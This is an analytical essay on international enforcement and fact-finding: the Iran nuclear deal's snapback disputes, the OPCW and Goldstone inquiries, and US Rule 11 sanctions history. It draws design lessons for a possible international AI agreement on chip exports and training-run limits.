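President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although Iran was complying at the time. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019. On 14 January 2020 the E3 referred Iran's conduct to the Joint Commission, and on 4 February the parties extended the discussion indefinitely, according to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*.

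The United States wanted faster action because a UN arms embargo on Iran was due to expire that October. On 14 August it asked the Council to extend the embargo, but only one other member voted in favour. Six days later it notified the Council of Iran's non-performance. It argued that paragraph 10 of Resolution 2231 named the United States among the "JCPOA participants" and that nothing in the resolution removed it from the list.

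Thirteen of the 15 Council members opposed the move, objecting that a state could not be a participant in a deal it had left. The United States had announced in 2018 that it was ceasing its participation, and it no longer sat on the Joint Commission, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out. The American reading had some support in the text, which does not specify what happens to the rights of a party that leaves. But that reading would have let a government with no remaining obligations under the deal end it for everyone else.

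The other members could not defeat the notice by voting. The United States could have vetoed any draft to keep the sanctions lifted, and without a vote the sanctions would have returned when the 30 days ran out. Their only defence was to deny that the Council had received a valid notice. Indonesia's ambassador, the Council's president that month, declined to take further action.

In September the United States declared that the sanctions were back. Other governments mostly ignored the declaration, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the Council that he could not act on it because its effect was uncertain. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

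Iran was not keeping to the deal when the Council rejected the American notice. By September 2020 it held about ten times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed. The E3 opposed the notice while pursuing a complaint about the same conduct.

### The European notice of 2025

By 2025 Iran was enriching some of its uranium to 60% purity. The deal's limit was 3.67%, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90% pure. The snapback provision was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect.

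On 12 June the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, which lets inspectors check its nuclear material under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), the finding rested on Iran's lack of cooperation with an inquiry into uranium traces at undeclared sites. It was therefore separate from the question of whether Iran had exceeded the limits in the 2015 deal, though politicians could easily treat the two as the same issue.

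Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, as Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026) notes, and the United States later joined the attack. Israel must have prepared the operation before the board voted, but Iran still had no time to remedy the breach before the bombing began. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency later that month.

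The E3 sent their notice to the Security Council on 28 August. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) summarises their evidence. Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the limit, and was running thousands of advanced centrifuges. It had also produced enriched material at prohibited sites and reduced the IAEA's monitoring. Most of this evidence came from IAEA inspections, so other governments did not have to trust European intelligence. The complaint that Iran had not accounted for its most highly enriched uranium was less straightforward after June, because American strikes had hit the entrance to the underground site where much of it probably was.

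The E3 had earlier offered to postpone snapback if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for this uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA reached an agreement in Cairo on resuming cooperation, but they did not publish the text. In *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025), Davenport reports that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, and the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, gave somewhat different accounts of it. The Europeans considered the agreement inadequate because it set no dates for access to the bombed sites.

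South Korea, which held the Council presidency, put the required draft to a vote on 19 September. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). A week later China and Russia proposed extending the deal and Resolution 2231 by six months, and the votes divided the same way (Security Council Report). The sanctions returned on 28 September (the evening of 27 September in New York).

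The 2025 draft resolution to continue sanctions relief received only four votes, so it would have failed even if no country had a veto. If every member that voted against it would also have voted for sanctions, the E3 had the nine votes needed for an ordinary sanctions resolution. Snapback mattered because Russia or China would have vetoed that resolution. In 2020, by contrast, snapback would have let the United States overrule almost the entire Council.

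### The arguments over the European notice

Iran, Russia and China denied that the E3 had standing to bring the charge, mainly on the ground that the E3 had broken the deal themselves. The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) complained that the Europeans had failed to make up for the economic harm of the American withdrawal, kept sanctions they were supposed to lift in October 2023, and imposed new ones on Iranian airlines and shipping companies. The Europeans replied that they had kept the earlier sanctions because Iran was already in breach.

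In *UN Sanctions on Iran*, Sedehi connects Iran's argument to the "clean hands" doctrine, the idea that a party cannot enforce an agreement it has itself broken. He notes that the International Court of Justice has repeatedly declined to dismiss cases on this ground at the preliminary stage, but has left open whether the doctrine could matter when it decides the merits. He thinks Iran's argument would be stronger if it rested on reciprocity and good faith.

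The E3 had a much better claim to standing than the United States because they had never left the deal, and a party accused of breaking an agreement is still a party to it. If an alleged breach were enough to remove the right to complain, almost every accused government would allege one by its accuser. The E3's own performance is more relevant to how far Iran was to blame. Iran stopped complying only after the United States had restored its sanctions, and the Europeans had not delivered the trade that Iran expected in return for its limits.

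Russia, China and Iran had a stronger case on procedure. The E3 opened a dispute in 2020 but suspended it, and never took it through the foreign ministers or the advisory board. The British representative told the Council in September 2025 that "all that is required" was a participant's notification of what it believed was significant non-performance.

The texts give each side some support. Paragraph 11 of the resolution mentions only the notice, and paragraph 10 "encourages" the parties to use the deal's dispute steps. But paragraph 37 of the deal defines the notice as one that follows those steps. It requires the notice to describe "good-faith efforts" to exhaust them, so serious but unfinished efforts could be enough. Sedehi adds that the E3 once rejected Iran's reasons for exceeding the limits partly because Iran had not exhausted the same procedure.

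The E3 could probably have avoided this objection by completing the earlier steps, which would have taken at most 35 days, followed by 30 days for the notice to the Council. They could have restarted the steps as late as 14 August and still finished by 18 October. But according to Security Council Report, they also wanted to finish before Russia took over the Council presidency in October, which would have meant starting by late July. Iran might have refused to take part so soon after the bombing, but its refusal would have helped the E3 show that they had tried.

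Each side also accused the other of bad faith. Iran saw proof of this in the E3's sending the notice just after foreign attacks on its nuclear sites. Araghchi said that Iran had offered workable proposals and had made progress with France on an extension, but that France could not get American approval. The E3 said Iran had not engaged seriously with their offer. Outsiders can't tell from the public accounts which side was right, because neither the Cairo agreement nor Iran's final proposal was public.

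The Europeans were open about wanting to put pressure on Iran before the provision expired, so Iran's allies could plausibly call the notice a negotiating tactic. But this political purpose had little bearing on whether the charge was true, since the IAEA had measured the uranium.

### Two versions of the law since October 2025

Resolution 2231 was due to end on 18 October 2025, and the Iranian nuclear issue was to leave the Council's agenda, unless the old sanctions had already returned. So whether the resolution ended depends on whether the E3's notice was valid.

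On 18 October 2025, China, Iran and Russia wrote to the Secretary-General to say that the resolution had ended (Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy, *Letter dated 18 October 2025*). In a second letter, they said they considered the IAEA's mandate to report under the resolution to have lapsed too (Fu, Iravani and Nebenzia, *Letter dated 30 October 2025*). The E3 and the United States hold that the old sanctions are back in force. The UN updated its website to list them, and Russia asked the Secretariat to remove the notice, arguing that UN staff should not take sides.

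Disagreement about the notice has made the sanctions hard to enforce. The Council committee that oversees them decides by consensus, so Russia or China can stop it from adding a company to the sanctions list or adopting an agenda. A dispute over who should lead the committee contributed to an eight-month deadlock in the Council, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026). At a Council meeting in March 2026, members first had to vote on whether to discuss the committee's work. According to a United Nations transcript, Britain argued that six resolutions were back in force and that the committee had to report every 90 days.

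Snapback also revived a panel of experts to investigate violations of the sanctions. Guterres proposed members, but the Council never approved them, so the panel had no experts in the year after its revival. Eleven Council members supported an American resolution to renew the panel's mandate, but Russia and China vetoed it on 17 September 2026 (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026)). France suggested that it would look for other ways to enforce the sanctions. One possible model is the monitoring team that several governments set up outside the UN after Russia ended the panel on North Korea in 2024.

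A week earlier, the IAEA board had reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. By then the United States and Iran had been at war for more than six months. Iran denied non-compliance and said it had refused access because of the American and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The agency still could not verify the bombed sites or the material in them. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers Council action unlikely because Russia and China oppose it. The drafters of snapback expected an ordinary referral to meet this kind of opposition.

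### Three questions that governments argued about as one

The accusers usually talked about Iran's uranium, and their opponents about the accusers' rights. These arguments answer different questions:

| Question | The United States in 2020 | The E3 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Was Iran exceeding the deal's limits? | Yes | Yes, by much more |
| Was the accuser entitled to bring the charge? | Probably not, since it had left the deal | Probably yes, though Iran, Russia and China disagree |
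| Did the accuser follow the procedure? | It did not use the earlier steps, which it could no longer take part in | It sent a notice, but had not completed the earlier steps |

Iran's representative told the Council in 2025 that his country had not breached the deal, although it had clearly enriched uranium above the 3.67% limit. Iran argues that it was lawfully responding to breaches by others. Paragraph 26 records Iran's warning that it would treat renewed American sanctions as grounds to stop performing, but it presents this only as something Iran "has stated", which does not mean the other parties agreed. Only a legal body could decide whether Iran's response was justified, since that cannot be settled by measuring the uranium.

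Nobody had clear authority to decide the other two questions either. Guterres's staff treated the effect of the 2020 American notice as unsettled and listed the sanctions after the 2025 European notice. These were practical decisions about what to publish, and they did not bind Russia or China.

Because a permanent member could win any vote, its opponents had a strong incentive to attack the notice's validity rather than the evidence. A procedure that let them contest the evidence might have produced a more useful debate, including a proper reply from Iran, and left fewer governments claiming that the entire process was void.

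### Who may accuse, and what should happen automatically

An AI agreement that copied snapback could have the same weakness. Such an agreement might lift controls on chip exports to a country in return for limits on that country's training runs. If the snapback rule worked like paragraph 11, a supplier that regretted the sales could restore the controls by announcing that it believed the country had exceeded the limits, without an inspector's report or any data-centre records.

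An AI agreement should specify when a government gains and loses the right to accuse. The simplest rule would end the right when a government withdraws or announces that it will no longer apply the agreement. That rule would have excluded the United States in 2020 and allowed the E3's complaint in 2025. An allegation that the accuser has broken its own commitments should open a second case, which the same body could hear alongside the first. The body would still examine the original accusation, but it could reduce or delay the penalty if the accuser's breach had led to the violation.

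Someone outside the dispute should also check, within a few days, that the accuser is eligible and has completed the earlier steps. This would mostly involve reading records, not judging anyone's motives, and both sides would know whether the case was valid before the countdown to penalties began.

A harder choice is what should trigger the penalty. If a technical body's finding had been enough to restore sanctions, the dispute over American standing would not have mattered, because no government would have needed to accuse Iran. But sanctions would have returned soon after Iran passed the limits in 2019, when the E3 still hoped that diplomacy would work. An automatic rule prevents governments from holding back as well as from abusing the charge. It would also put inspectors under great pressure, since their report alone would trigger the penalty. Requiring both an eligible government's request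 and a technical finding would preserve some discretion while preventing a penalty based only on the accuser's word.

Even then, the technical body could give a clear answer only if the rule was clear. Iran's 3.67% enrichment limit was easy to compare with a measurement, but a ban on activities that "substantially increase the risk" of superintelligence would be too vague to enforce safely with an automatic penalty.

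The E3 were weeks from losing snapback, which encouraged them to act before they had completed the earlier steps. An agreement could avoid this by pausing the countdown to expiry while a complaint is pending, and limiting the pause so that an accuser could not keep old penalties available forever.

An automatic penalty also works only if governments carry it out. Davenport warned in 2025 that some states might ignore the restored sanctions, and that UN sanctions would add little economic pressure because US sanctions had already ended most trade with Iran. No state had to consent to restoring the sanctions, but Russia and China had to agree to list new companies or appoint investigators. In an AI agreement, a penalty that suppliers could impose themselves, such as withholding new chips, would be easier to enforce than one that depended on a committee where the accused's allies could block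 any decision.

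## Due process in international fact-finding

The Iran deal allowed a permanent member of the Security Council to restore sanctions before anyone independent had weighed Iran's answer to the accusation. International fact-finding missions are meant to weigh such answers. They are temporary groups of experts that gather evidence about a disputed event and report on it. Such missions have investigated chemical attacks in Syria and the 2008–09 war in Gaza. In both cases, the accused government or its allies denounced the inquiry as well as its findings.

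### The rules and their legal force

The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Fact-finding by the United Nations* (1991) covers missions on threats to peace and security. The UN human rights office published more detailed guidance for commissions of inquiry in 2015.

| | 1991 declaration | 2015 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The Secretary-General keeps lists of experts | Candidates need a record of independence and disclose earlier writings, political ties and financial interests |
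| Impartiality | Members take no instructions from governments | Members sign a declaration and investigate all sides with equal vigour |
| Notice | A mission needs a clear mandate and the state's consent to enter | The commission publishes its mandate and methods at the start |
| Reply | The states concerned can comment at every stage and have their views published with the results | The commission decides how to reflect a government's answers and whether to share a draft |
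| Witnesses | Nobody should suffer for talking to a mission | Investigators protect identities and obtain consent before using testimony |
| Corroboration | No rule | Ideally two further independent sources, sometimes one |
| Standard of proof | No rule | Usually "reasonable grounds to believe"; the commission should state which standard it uses |

The *Siracusa Guidelines for International, Regional and National Fact-Finding Bodies* draw on advice from more than 80 experts. Under the guidelines, members should formally declare that they will be impartial, and each inquiry should write down its methods and priorities in advance (Harwood, *Navigating between principle and pragmatism*, 2018).

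None of these texts is legally binding. The General Assembly adopted its declaration without a vote, but its resolutions on such matters are recommendations. The human rights guidance includes model rules, which apply only if a commission adopts them. Binding duties have to come from another source, such as a treaty or a Security Council decision.

The accused state's right of reply is weaker in the newer guidance than in the declaration. The model rules do not mention one. Commissions often send the government a copy of the report a few days before publication, which gives it time to prepare a response but not to correct a mistake. One reason may be that a draft can help a hostile government identify who spoke to the commission. People accused by name have better protection, because UN principles on impunity require a commission to seek corroboration and hear their side before naming them.

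The guidance is flexible about what counts as corroboration. For example, an investigator who sees scars consistent with an allegation of torture can count that observation as the second source. The scars support the claim that someone inflicted the injury but are much weaker evidence of who did it, so each part of a charge may need its own corroboration.

"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a fairly low standard. The UN commission on North Korea took it to mean reliable information, consistent with other material, that would give an ordinarily prudent person reason to believe something happened. Harwood notes that judges at the International Criminal Court use the same phrase when deciding whether to issue an arrest warrant. The standard is suitable for opening a case, but a criminal conviction requires far more. The commission on Libya used the balance of probabilities, which means more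 likely than not.

### Three investigations in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. When reports of chlorine attacks followed, the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission in April 2014 to determine whether chemical weapons had been used, but gave it no mandate to name the attacker. In August 2015 the Security Council created the UN-OPCW Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible, but only for incidents where the Fact-Finding Mission had concluded that chemical use was at least likely. After the Mechanism closed in 2017, the OPCW's members assigned that task to a new Investigation and Identification Team.

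This division let governments accept that an attack had happened without agreeing on who was responsible. But it also prevented the Mechanism from taking up a case that the Fact-Finding Mission had wrongly left unresolved.

Outside Syria, the OPCW still has no standing mandate to identify attackers. It has confirmed that battlefield samples from Ukraine contained CS, a riot-control agent that the convention bans as a method of warfare. But according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), a system for identifying perpetrators in any country other than Syria would need a separate decision by the members.

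### Samples and witnesses

OPCW inspectors prefer to collect their own samples, seal them and have more than one approved laboratory test them. They could not safely collect samples at Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held town where sarin killed dozens of people on 4 April 2017. Instead they attended autopsies in Turkey and accepted samples that other people said they had taken at the scene. Nobody could fully document where those samples had been before the inspectors received them.

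Russia objected to this gap, which would have been serious if all the samples had come from the government's opponents. But the Syrian government also handed over samples from the town, and these contained sarin too. They were good evidence that someone had released sarin there, but much weaker evidence about who had done it, because they could also have contained sarin if, as Syria and Russia suggested, someone had set off a device on the ground to incriminate the government.

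The choice of witnesses was open to a similar objection. The inspectors interviewed many of them outside Syria and found some through organisations that Russia regarded as allies of the rebels. Witnesses supplied by the accused side could be biased the other way. In April 2018 Russia brought 17 people to The Hague to deny that a chemical attack had taken place in Douma, near Damascus. Syrian government forces had just retaken the town, so anyone who planned to go home had a strong reason not to contradict the government.

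### The Mechanism's grades

The Mechanism's three leaders adopted a scale that rated evidence as "overwhelming" (highly convincing), "substantial" (very solid) or "sufficient" (credible and reliable enough to support a finding). The truth commission for El Salvador used the same three labels in 1993 but defined "sufficient" as more evidence for a finding than against it.

| Incident | The Mechanism's conclusion |
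|---|---|
| Talmenes, April 2014 | Sufficient information that a Syrian military helicopter dropped a device at one impact site, releasing a toxic substance |
| Marea, August 2015 | Sufficient information that Islamic State was the only group with the means and motive to use sulphur mustard there |
| Kafr Zeita, April 2014 | No finding on who was responsible |
| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | "Confident" that Syria was responsible for releasing the sarin |

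The Mechanism appears never to have used either of its two higher grades to blame anyone, so in practice its scale worked much like a choice between "finding" and "no finding". It said it was "confident" in its finding about Khan Shaykhun, but that word was not one of the three grades, so readers could not easily tell whether the case was stronger than the one about Talmenes.

The Khan Shaykhun report disclosed evidence that conflicted with its findings. Hospital records showed 57 patients admitted before the attack was supposed to have happened. The Mechanism could not establish whether this reflected a staged event or bad record-keeping in an emergency. Grading each step of the argument separately would have helped, because the admission times cast some doubt on when the attack happened but none on whether the samples contained sarin.

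### How the mandate ended

On 24 October 2017, two days before the Mechanism delivered its report on Khan Shaykhun, Russia vetoed a renewal of its mandate. Russia argued that the Council should read the report first. After reading it, Russia vetoed two more drafts in November, including one that would have extended the mandate by only 30 days.

Russia complained that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had taken no samples when they visited Shayrat, the Syrian air base allegedly used for the attack. A visit to the town would have improved the evidence. Russia offered to extend the Mechanism on terms that included a new investigation of Khan Shaykhun, but only four of the Council's 15 members voted for that draft. The Mechanism then closed, so it could not fill the gaps in its evidence.

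In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to have its secretariat identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. Russia argued that only the Security Council could authorise this, but it had no veto at the OPCW. The secretariat's Investigation and Identification Team has therefore survived objections like those that ended the Mechanism.

### The dispute over Douma

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission reached the scene in Douma two weeks after the alleged chemical attack. In March 2019 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine as a weapon. An internal assessment then leaked in which Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, judged it more probable that someone had placed the two gas cylinders by hand than that they had fallen from an aircraft. Russia and Syria presented the leak as proof that the OPCW had suppressed evidence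 of a staged attack.

The OPCW's Director-General replied that Henderson's work concerned who was responsible, which was outside the Fact-Finding Mission's mandate. But how the cylinders arrived is also relevant to whether there was an attack at all. An OPCW inquiry in 2020 found that Henderson and another former inspector had breached confidentiality. Even if they had, that was irrelevant to whether his calculations were right.

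In a 2023 report, the Investigation and Identification Team considered and rejected the theory that the attack was staged. It found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people. By then the dispute had run for almost four years. If the Fact-Finding Mission had published Henderson's dissent, as the nuclear test ban's rules would allow, and added a technical answer, Russia would still have quoted the dissent, but it would have been harder to claim that the dissent had been suppressed.

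### What access since 2025 has added

President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor promised to cooperate. Between March 2025 and March 2026, OPCW staff visited 20 of the more than 100 places that may have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. They also received over 50,000 pages of documents. According to the OPCW, the new information supports its earlier conclusion that the Assad government hid the extent of the programme.

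In January 2026 the Investigation and Identification Team reported reasonable grounds to believe that a helicopter under the control of Assad's forces had dropped a gas cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people. That attack came more than two years after the one the Mechanism had been unable to resolve. This time investigators had access to Syrian territory and original documents. But the new government includes Assad's wartime enemies, so its help needs the same scrutiny as his government's denials. The discoveries also do not establish who dropped the cylinders in Douma.

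A cooperative government can lose evidence too. The OPCW had advised Syria to safeguard 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, officials said someone had removed the cylinders a month earlier and that they had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard. Syria promised to investigate. Inspectors would probably have suspected a cover-up if this had happened under Assad, and they can't yet rule one out in this case.

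### The Gaza mission's mandate

In January 2009 the UN Human Rights Council voted to investigate violations by Israel against Palestinians during the war in Gaza. The resolution did not cover violations by Hamas, which had fired rockets at Israeli towns. Several people therefore declined to serve on the mission. The South African judge Richard Goldstone agreed to lead it only after the Council's president widened the mandate to include violations by all sides.

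Israel still refused to take part, arguing that the president could not change what the Council had voted for. Critics also objected to one of the four members, the law professor Christine Chinkin, who during the war had signed a public letter describing Israel's actions as aggression. Under guidance the UN published later, candidates' earlier public statements should not create even a perception of bias.

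Israel's complaint about the original resolution was justified, since the Council had in effect named the culprit before the inquiry began. The wider mandate largely corrected this, and the mission later accused Hamas as well as Israel of war crimes. But a government that distrusted the Council had some reason to doubt that a letter from the Council's president had made the inquiry fair.

Without Israel's cooperation, the mission held public hearings in Gaza and Geneva and took Israel's position from official statements. It made some findings "in the absence of any information refuting the allegations". On Harwood's reading, these included a finding that Israel had a policy of deliberately attacking civilians. Israel answered that the mission had not seen sensitive intelligence that Israel had felt unable to provide. Goldstone replied in October 2009 that a government which withheld the facts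 could not fairly blame the mission for the result.

### Goldstone's reconsideration

In April 2011 Goldstone wrote in *With hindsight, my Gaza report needs revising* that his report "would have been a different document" if he had known what he had since learned. He had come to believe that Israel had not intentionally targeted civilians "as a matter of policy". One of his examples was the shelling of a house that killed more than 20 members of the Samouni family. According to Israeli investigators, a commander had apparently misread a drone image. The mission could not have discovered this alone, because only Israel had the image.

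However, the new evidence was one-sided because it came from the Israeli military's investigations of itself. A UN follow-up committee led by the New York judge Mary McGowan Davis had acknowledged that Israel examined about 400 allegations, but found no sign that it had investigated the people who planned and ordered the operation. Evidence about one commander's mistake does little to show whether a policy existed.

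The three other members rejected Goldstone's revision in a joint statement published in The Guardian, *Goldstone report* (2011). As quoted by the Palestinian news service JMCC, they wrote that "nothing of substance has appeared" that would change the findings. They also wrote that the UN had no procedure for reconsidering such a report. They were right about the procedure, but its absence was a defect. Goldstone had new information about particular incidents, and nobody had the authority to reopen those findings, hear both sides and publish a correction.

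The mission's conclusions also combined findings about individual incidents with a claim about policy, which needed different evidence because soldiers can deliberately attack civilians without orders from their leaders. Amnesty International USA's *Israel's Campaign to Avoid Accountability for War Crimes Must be Rejected* (2011) stressed that Goldstone had withdrawn only the policy claim. If the original report had graded that claim separately, he could have revised it without appearing to disown the other findings.

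### Whether silence may count against the accused

A government that refuses to cooperate with an inquiry still has a right of reply. Investigators can keep inviting it to answer, look for its position in public statements, and show it the draft. The UN commission on North Korea invited the government to make factual corrections to its draft findings, but the government did not respond. A government's refusal should not give it the power to stop the inquiry. UN commissions have repeatedly reached conclusions without entering the country concerned.

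It is harder to decide whether a state's silence is itself evidence. The European Court of Human Rights has sometimes shifted the burden of proof to a government when only that government knew what had happened and the other evidence pointed strongly to a violation. Harwood also cites the legal scholar Frédéric Mégret, who warns that investigators must not use adverse findings to punish a state for not participating. The findings have to be the best reading of the evidence.

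How much a government's refusal to take part should count against it depends on how often innocent governments would also refuse. Suppose a panel initially considers guilt and innocence equally likely, and 80% of guilty governments would refuse. If 60% of innocent governments would also refuse, because they distrust the panel or have secrets to protect, a refusal raises the probability of guilt only from 50% to 57%. If only 20% of innocent governments would refuse, it rises to 80%.

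A fair mandate and a safe way to answer, such as showing sensitive records to a few vetted experts, therefore make a refusal more informative. Israel had grounds for distrust and real military secrets, so its silence in 2009 was weak evidence of wrongdoing. A government that refused to show a neutral panel the job logs from one data centre, under strict confidentiality, would have a much poorer excuse. Even then, the panel should have some independent sign of a breach before it counts the refusal as evidence. Otherwise a rival could make a baseless accusation and use the refusal to support it.

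### How people quote an uncertain finding

Graded findings are more accurate than bare verdicts, but people often omit the grade when they repeat them. SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats* states that OPCW investigations "proved" that Syria had used chemical weapons, although the standard used by the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team is "reasonable grounds to believe". SIPRI is a respected research institute with no evident wish to mislead, and the conclusion is probably right, but a hostile government could just as easily present a much weaker finding as proof.

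After Goldstone's article, Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs declared in *Behind the Headlines* that the report had been refuted "by Goldstone himself". Human Rights Watch (2011) answered that the article did not vindicate Israel or relieve it of its duty to investigate. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hamas targeted Israeli citizens* pointed out that the charge against Hamas still stood.

A low grade is especially easy to misuse because it can mean either that investigators examined good records and found little sign of a breach, or that they saw almost nothing because the accused kept them out. The accused will quote either result as an acquittal, and the accuser will say the investigators found "some evidence". The American compliance term "concern" has a similar fault.

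Investigators could make such distortions easier to expose by reporting how much access they had separately from how strongly the evidence points to a breach. For a suspected training run, a panel might write that it saw all of a site's power records but none of its job logs, and could not determine whether the run exceeded the limit. It could put that sentence at the top of the report and add that the result neither establishes a breach nor clears the operator. Politicians would still quote selectively, but journalists and other governments could easily check the quotation against that sentence.

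## Penalties for abusive claims and protection for honest reports

The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties provide penalties for governments that abuse the right to request an inspection, but nobody has imposed one. Courts have much more experience of deterring bad claims. The best-studied example is Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern non-criminal lawsuits in federal courts. The courts' rule-makers made penalties for baseless filings compulsory in 1983, then dropped that requirement in 1993.

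### Compulsory penalties, 1983 to 1993

Under the original 1937 rule, a lawyer who signed a filing certified that there was good ground for it. Judges could discipline lawyers who willfully broke the rule, but rarely did. The 1983 version required lawyers to make a "reasonable inquiry" into the facts and the law before filing, so a lawyer could break the rule through carelessness. It also required judges to impose a sanction when they found a violation.

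Disputes over sanctions then multiplied. *Report on the 1993 Amendments to Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11* (Berman, Hasselbarth and Klidonas, 2010) quotes an estimate of about 25 reported cases in the rule's first 45 years and at least 6,000 in the decade after 1983. Lawyers had a financial reason to complain about each other, because judges usually made the offender pay the other side's legal fees.

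Critics feared that the rule would discourage civil rights claims, which often rest on new legal arguments or on facts that only the defendant knows. Wiggins and Willging examined this in *Rule 11*, a 1991 study from the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency. They surveyed 751 federal district judges, of whom 583 replied, and searched the records of about 55,000 cases in five districts. They estimated that Rule 11 disputes arose in 2.0 to 3.1% of all cases, depending on the district, but in 3.6 to 6.9% of civil rights cases. The difference in sanction rates was proportionally smaller. Judges imposed sanctions in 25 to 41% of their Rule 11 rulings in civil rights cases, compared with 20 to 31% overall.

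Willging also read the files of the 54 civil rights cases that had led to sanctions. He concluded that judges had punished a good-faith argument for changing the law in few, if any, of them. This is somewhat reassuring about how judges used the rule, but court files don't include claims that lawyers were afraid to bring.

Kritzer and Zemans looked for those missing claims in *Local Legal Culture and the Control of Litigation*. In spring 1991 they sent questionnaires to 4,496 lawyers in 11 federal districts. They received 3,358 replies and analysed the 2,421 from lawyers who practised mainly in one of these districts. In the previous year, 7.7% of these lawyers had worked on a case in which a judge imposed Rule 11 sanctions, and 18.3% had turned down a client, advised against a suit or advised a client to settle, primarily because of the rule.

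Some of those were presumably bad cases that the rule was meant to stop. But the survey counted lawyers who had advised against suits they thought had some merit. The rule also affected some lawyers more than others. Kritzer and Zemans's regression implies that the odds of giving up a case were about three times as high for lawyers who specialised in representing civil rights plaintiffs as for plaintiffs' lawyers with no main specialty. Lawyers in very small firms were also more likely to give up cases. Small states might react to treaty penalties in the same way, since they have less money to investigate a suspicion and more to fear from a fine.

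Rule 11 also gave lawyers a new accusation to make. In Wiggins and Willging's survey, 38% of judges thought that at least half of all requests for sanctions were groundless, and half of the judges thought the rule made lawyers more hostile to each other. Judges also applied the rule very differently. One judge in Arizona imposed sanctions in 57% of rulings, while another imposed none.

Even so, 80% of the judges wanted to keep the rule as it was. They may have seen its benefits more easily than its costs, because clients whom lawyers had turned away never reached their courtrooms. Most judges rated prompt rulings on requests to dismiss a case as more effective against groundless suits than Rule 11.

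### Twenty-one days to withdraw

The 1993 revision let judges decide whether to impose a sanction and gave lawyers a chance to withdraw a challenged filing. Someone who wants sanctions must now send the other side a request describing exactly what was wrong with the filing, then wait 21 days before taking the request to the judge. If the other side withdraws or corrects the filing in that time, the request cannot go ahead. Berman and colleagues explain that under the old rule people sometimes kept pursuing doubtful claims because dropping one could look like an admission of guilt.

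The revision also extended the duty of honesty, so a lawyer can now face sanctions for continuing to argue a claim after learning that it has no merit, even if the claim was reasonable at first. Fines normally go to the court instead of the opponent, which gives opponents less reason to ask for them. Judges can instead issue a reprimand or strike out the filing. Rule 11 now requires judges to describe the conduct they are punishing and explain why.

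A judge can still start sanctions proceedings without a request, and then the lawyer doesn't get 21 days to withdraw the filing. For that reason, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, ruled in 2003 that the judge in such a case must find that the lawyer acted in bad faith, not just that the filing was unreasonable.

Most judges, and most lawyers on both sides, supported the option to withdraw. *Report of a Survey Concerning Rule 11, Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (Shapard, Cort and colleagues, 1995) found support among 70% of judges, 80% of plaintiffs' lawyers and 61% of defendants' lawyers. *Report of a Survey of United States District Judges' Experiences and Views* (Rauma and Willging, 2005) received responses from 278 of 400 judges, after the House of Representatives had voted to make sanctions compulsory again. It found that 86% of judges supported the withdrawal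 period and 91% opposed compulsory sanctions. Among judges appointed before 1992, 45% thought the withdrawal period had reduced Rule 11 disputes and 5% thought it had increased them.

The softer rule does not seem to have led to a large increase in baseless suits. In the 2005 survey, 85% of judges called groundless litigation a small problem at most, compared with 60% in 1995. But the surveys recorded the impressions of somewhat different groups of judges, and other things had changed in those ten years. Neither survey measured whether lawyers had begun to accept the good cases they once turned down.

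### Making the loser pay

In most Western countries the losing side in a lawsuit pays the winner's legal costs, but in the United States each side usually pays its own. Suppose a claimant has a probability p of winning an award J, and that the claimant's costs are C and the defendant's are D. If each side pays its own costs, suing is worth

p × J − C.

If the loser pays, it is worth

p × J − (1 − p) × (C + D).

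The second figure is lower whenever p is less than D/(C + D). With an award of 200 and costs of 50 on each side, the values are:

| Chance of winning | Each side pays its own costs | Loser pays |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −10 | −40 |
| 40% | 30 | 20 |
| 60% | 70 | 80 |
| 90% | 130 | 170 |

A loser-pays rule therefore rewards strong claims and discourages weak ones. In this example, the dividing line is a 50% chance of winning. If the defendant spends 150 instead of 50, the line moves to 75%, so a wealthy defendant could deter a poorer accuser by hiring more lawyers and experts.

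Florida applied a loser-pays rule to medical malpractice claims from 1980 to 1985. Hughes and Snyder (1995), in *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules*, found that patients won more often at trial under the rule and received larger awards and settlements. They concluded that the quality of the claims had improved. But the rule may also have changed which cases settled, so trials with and without the rule may not be comparable.

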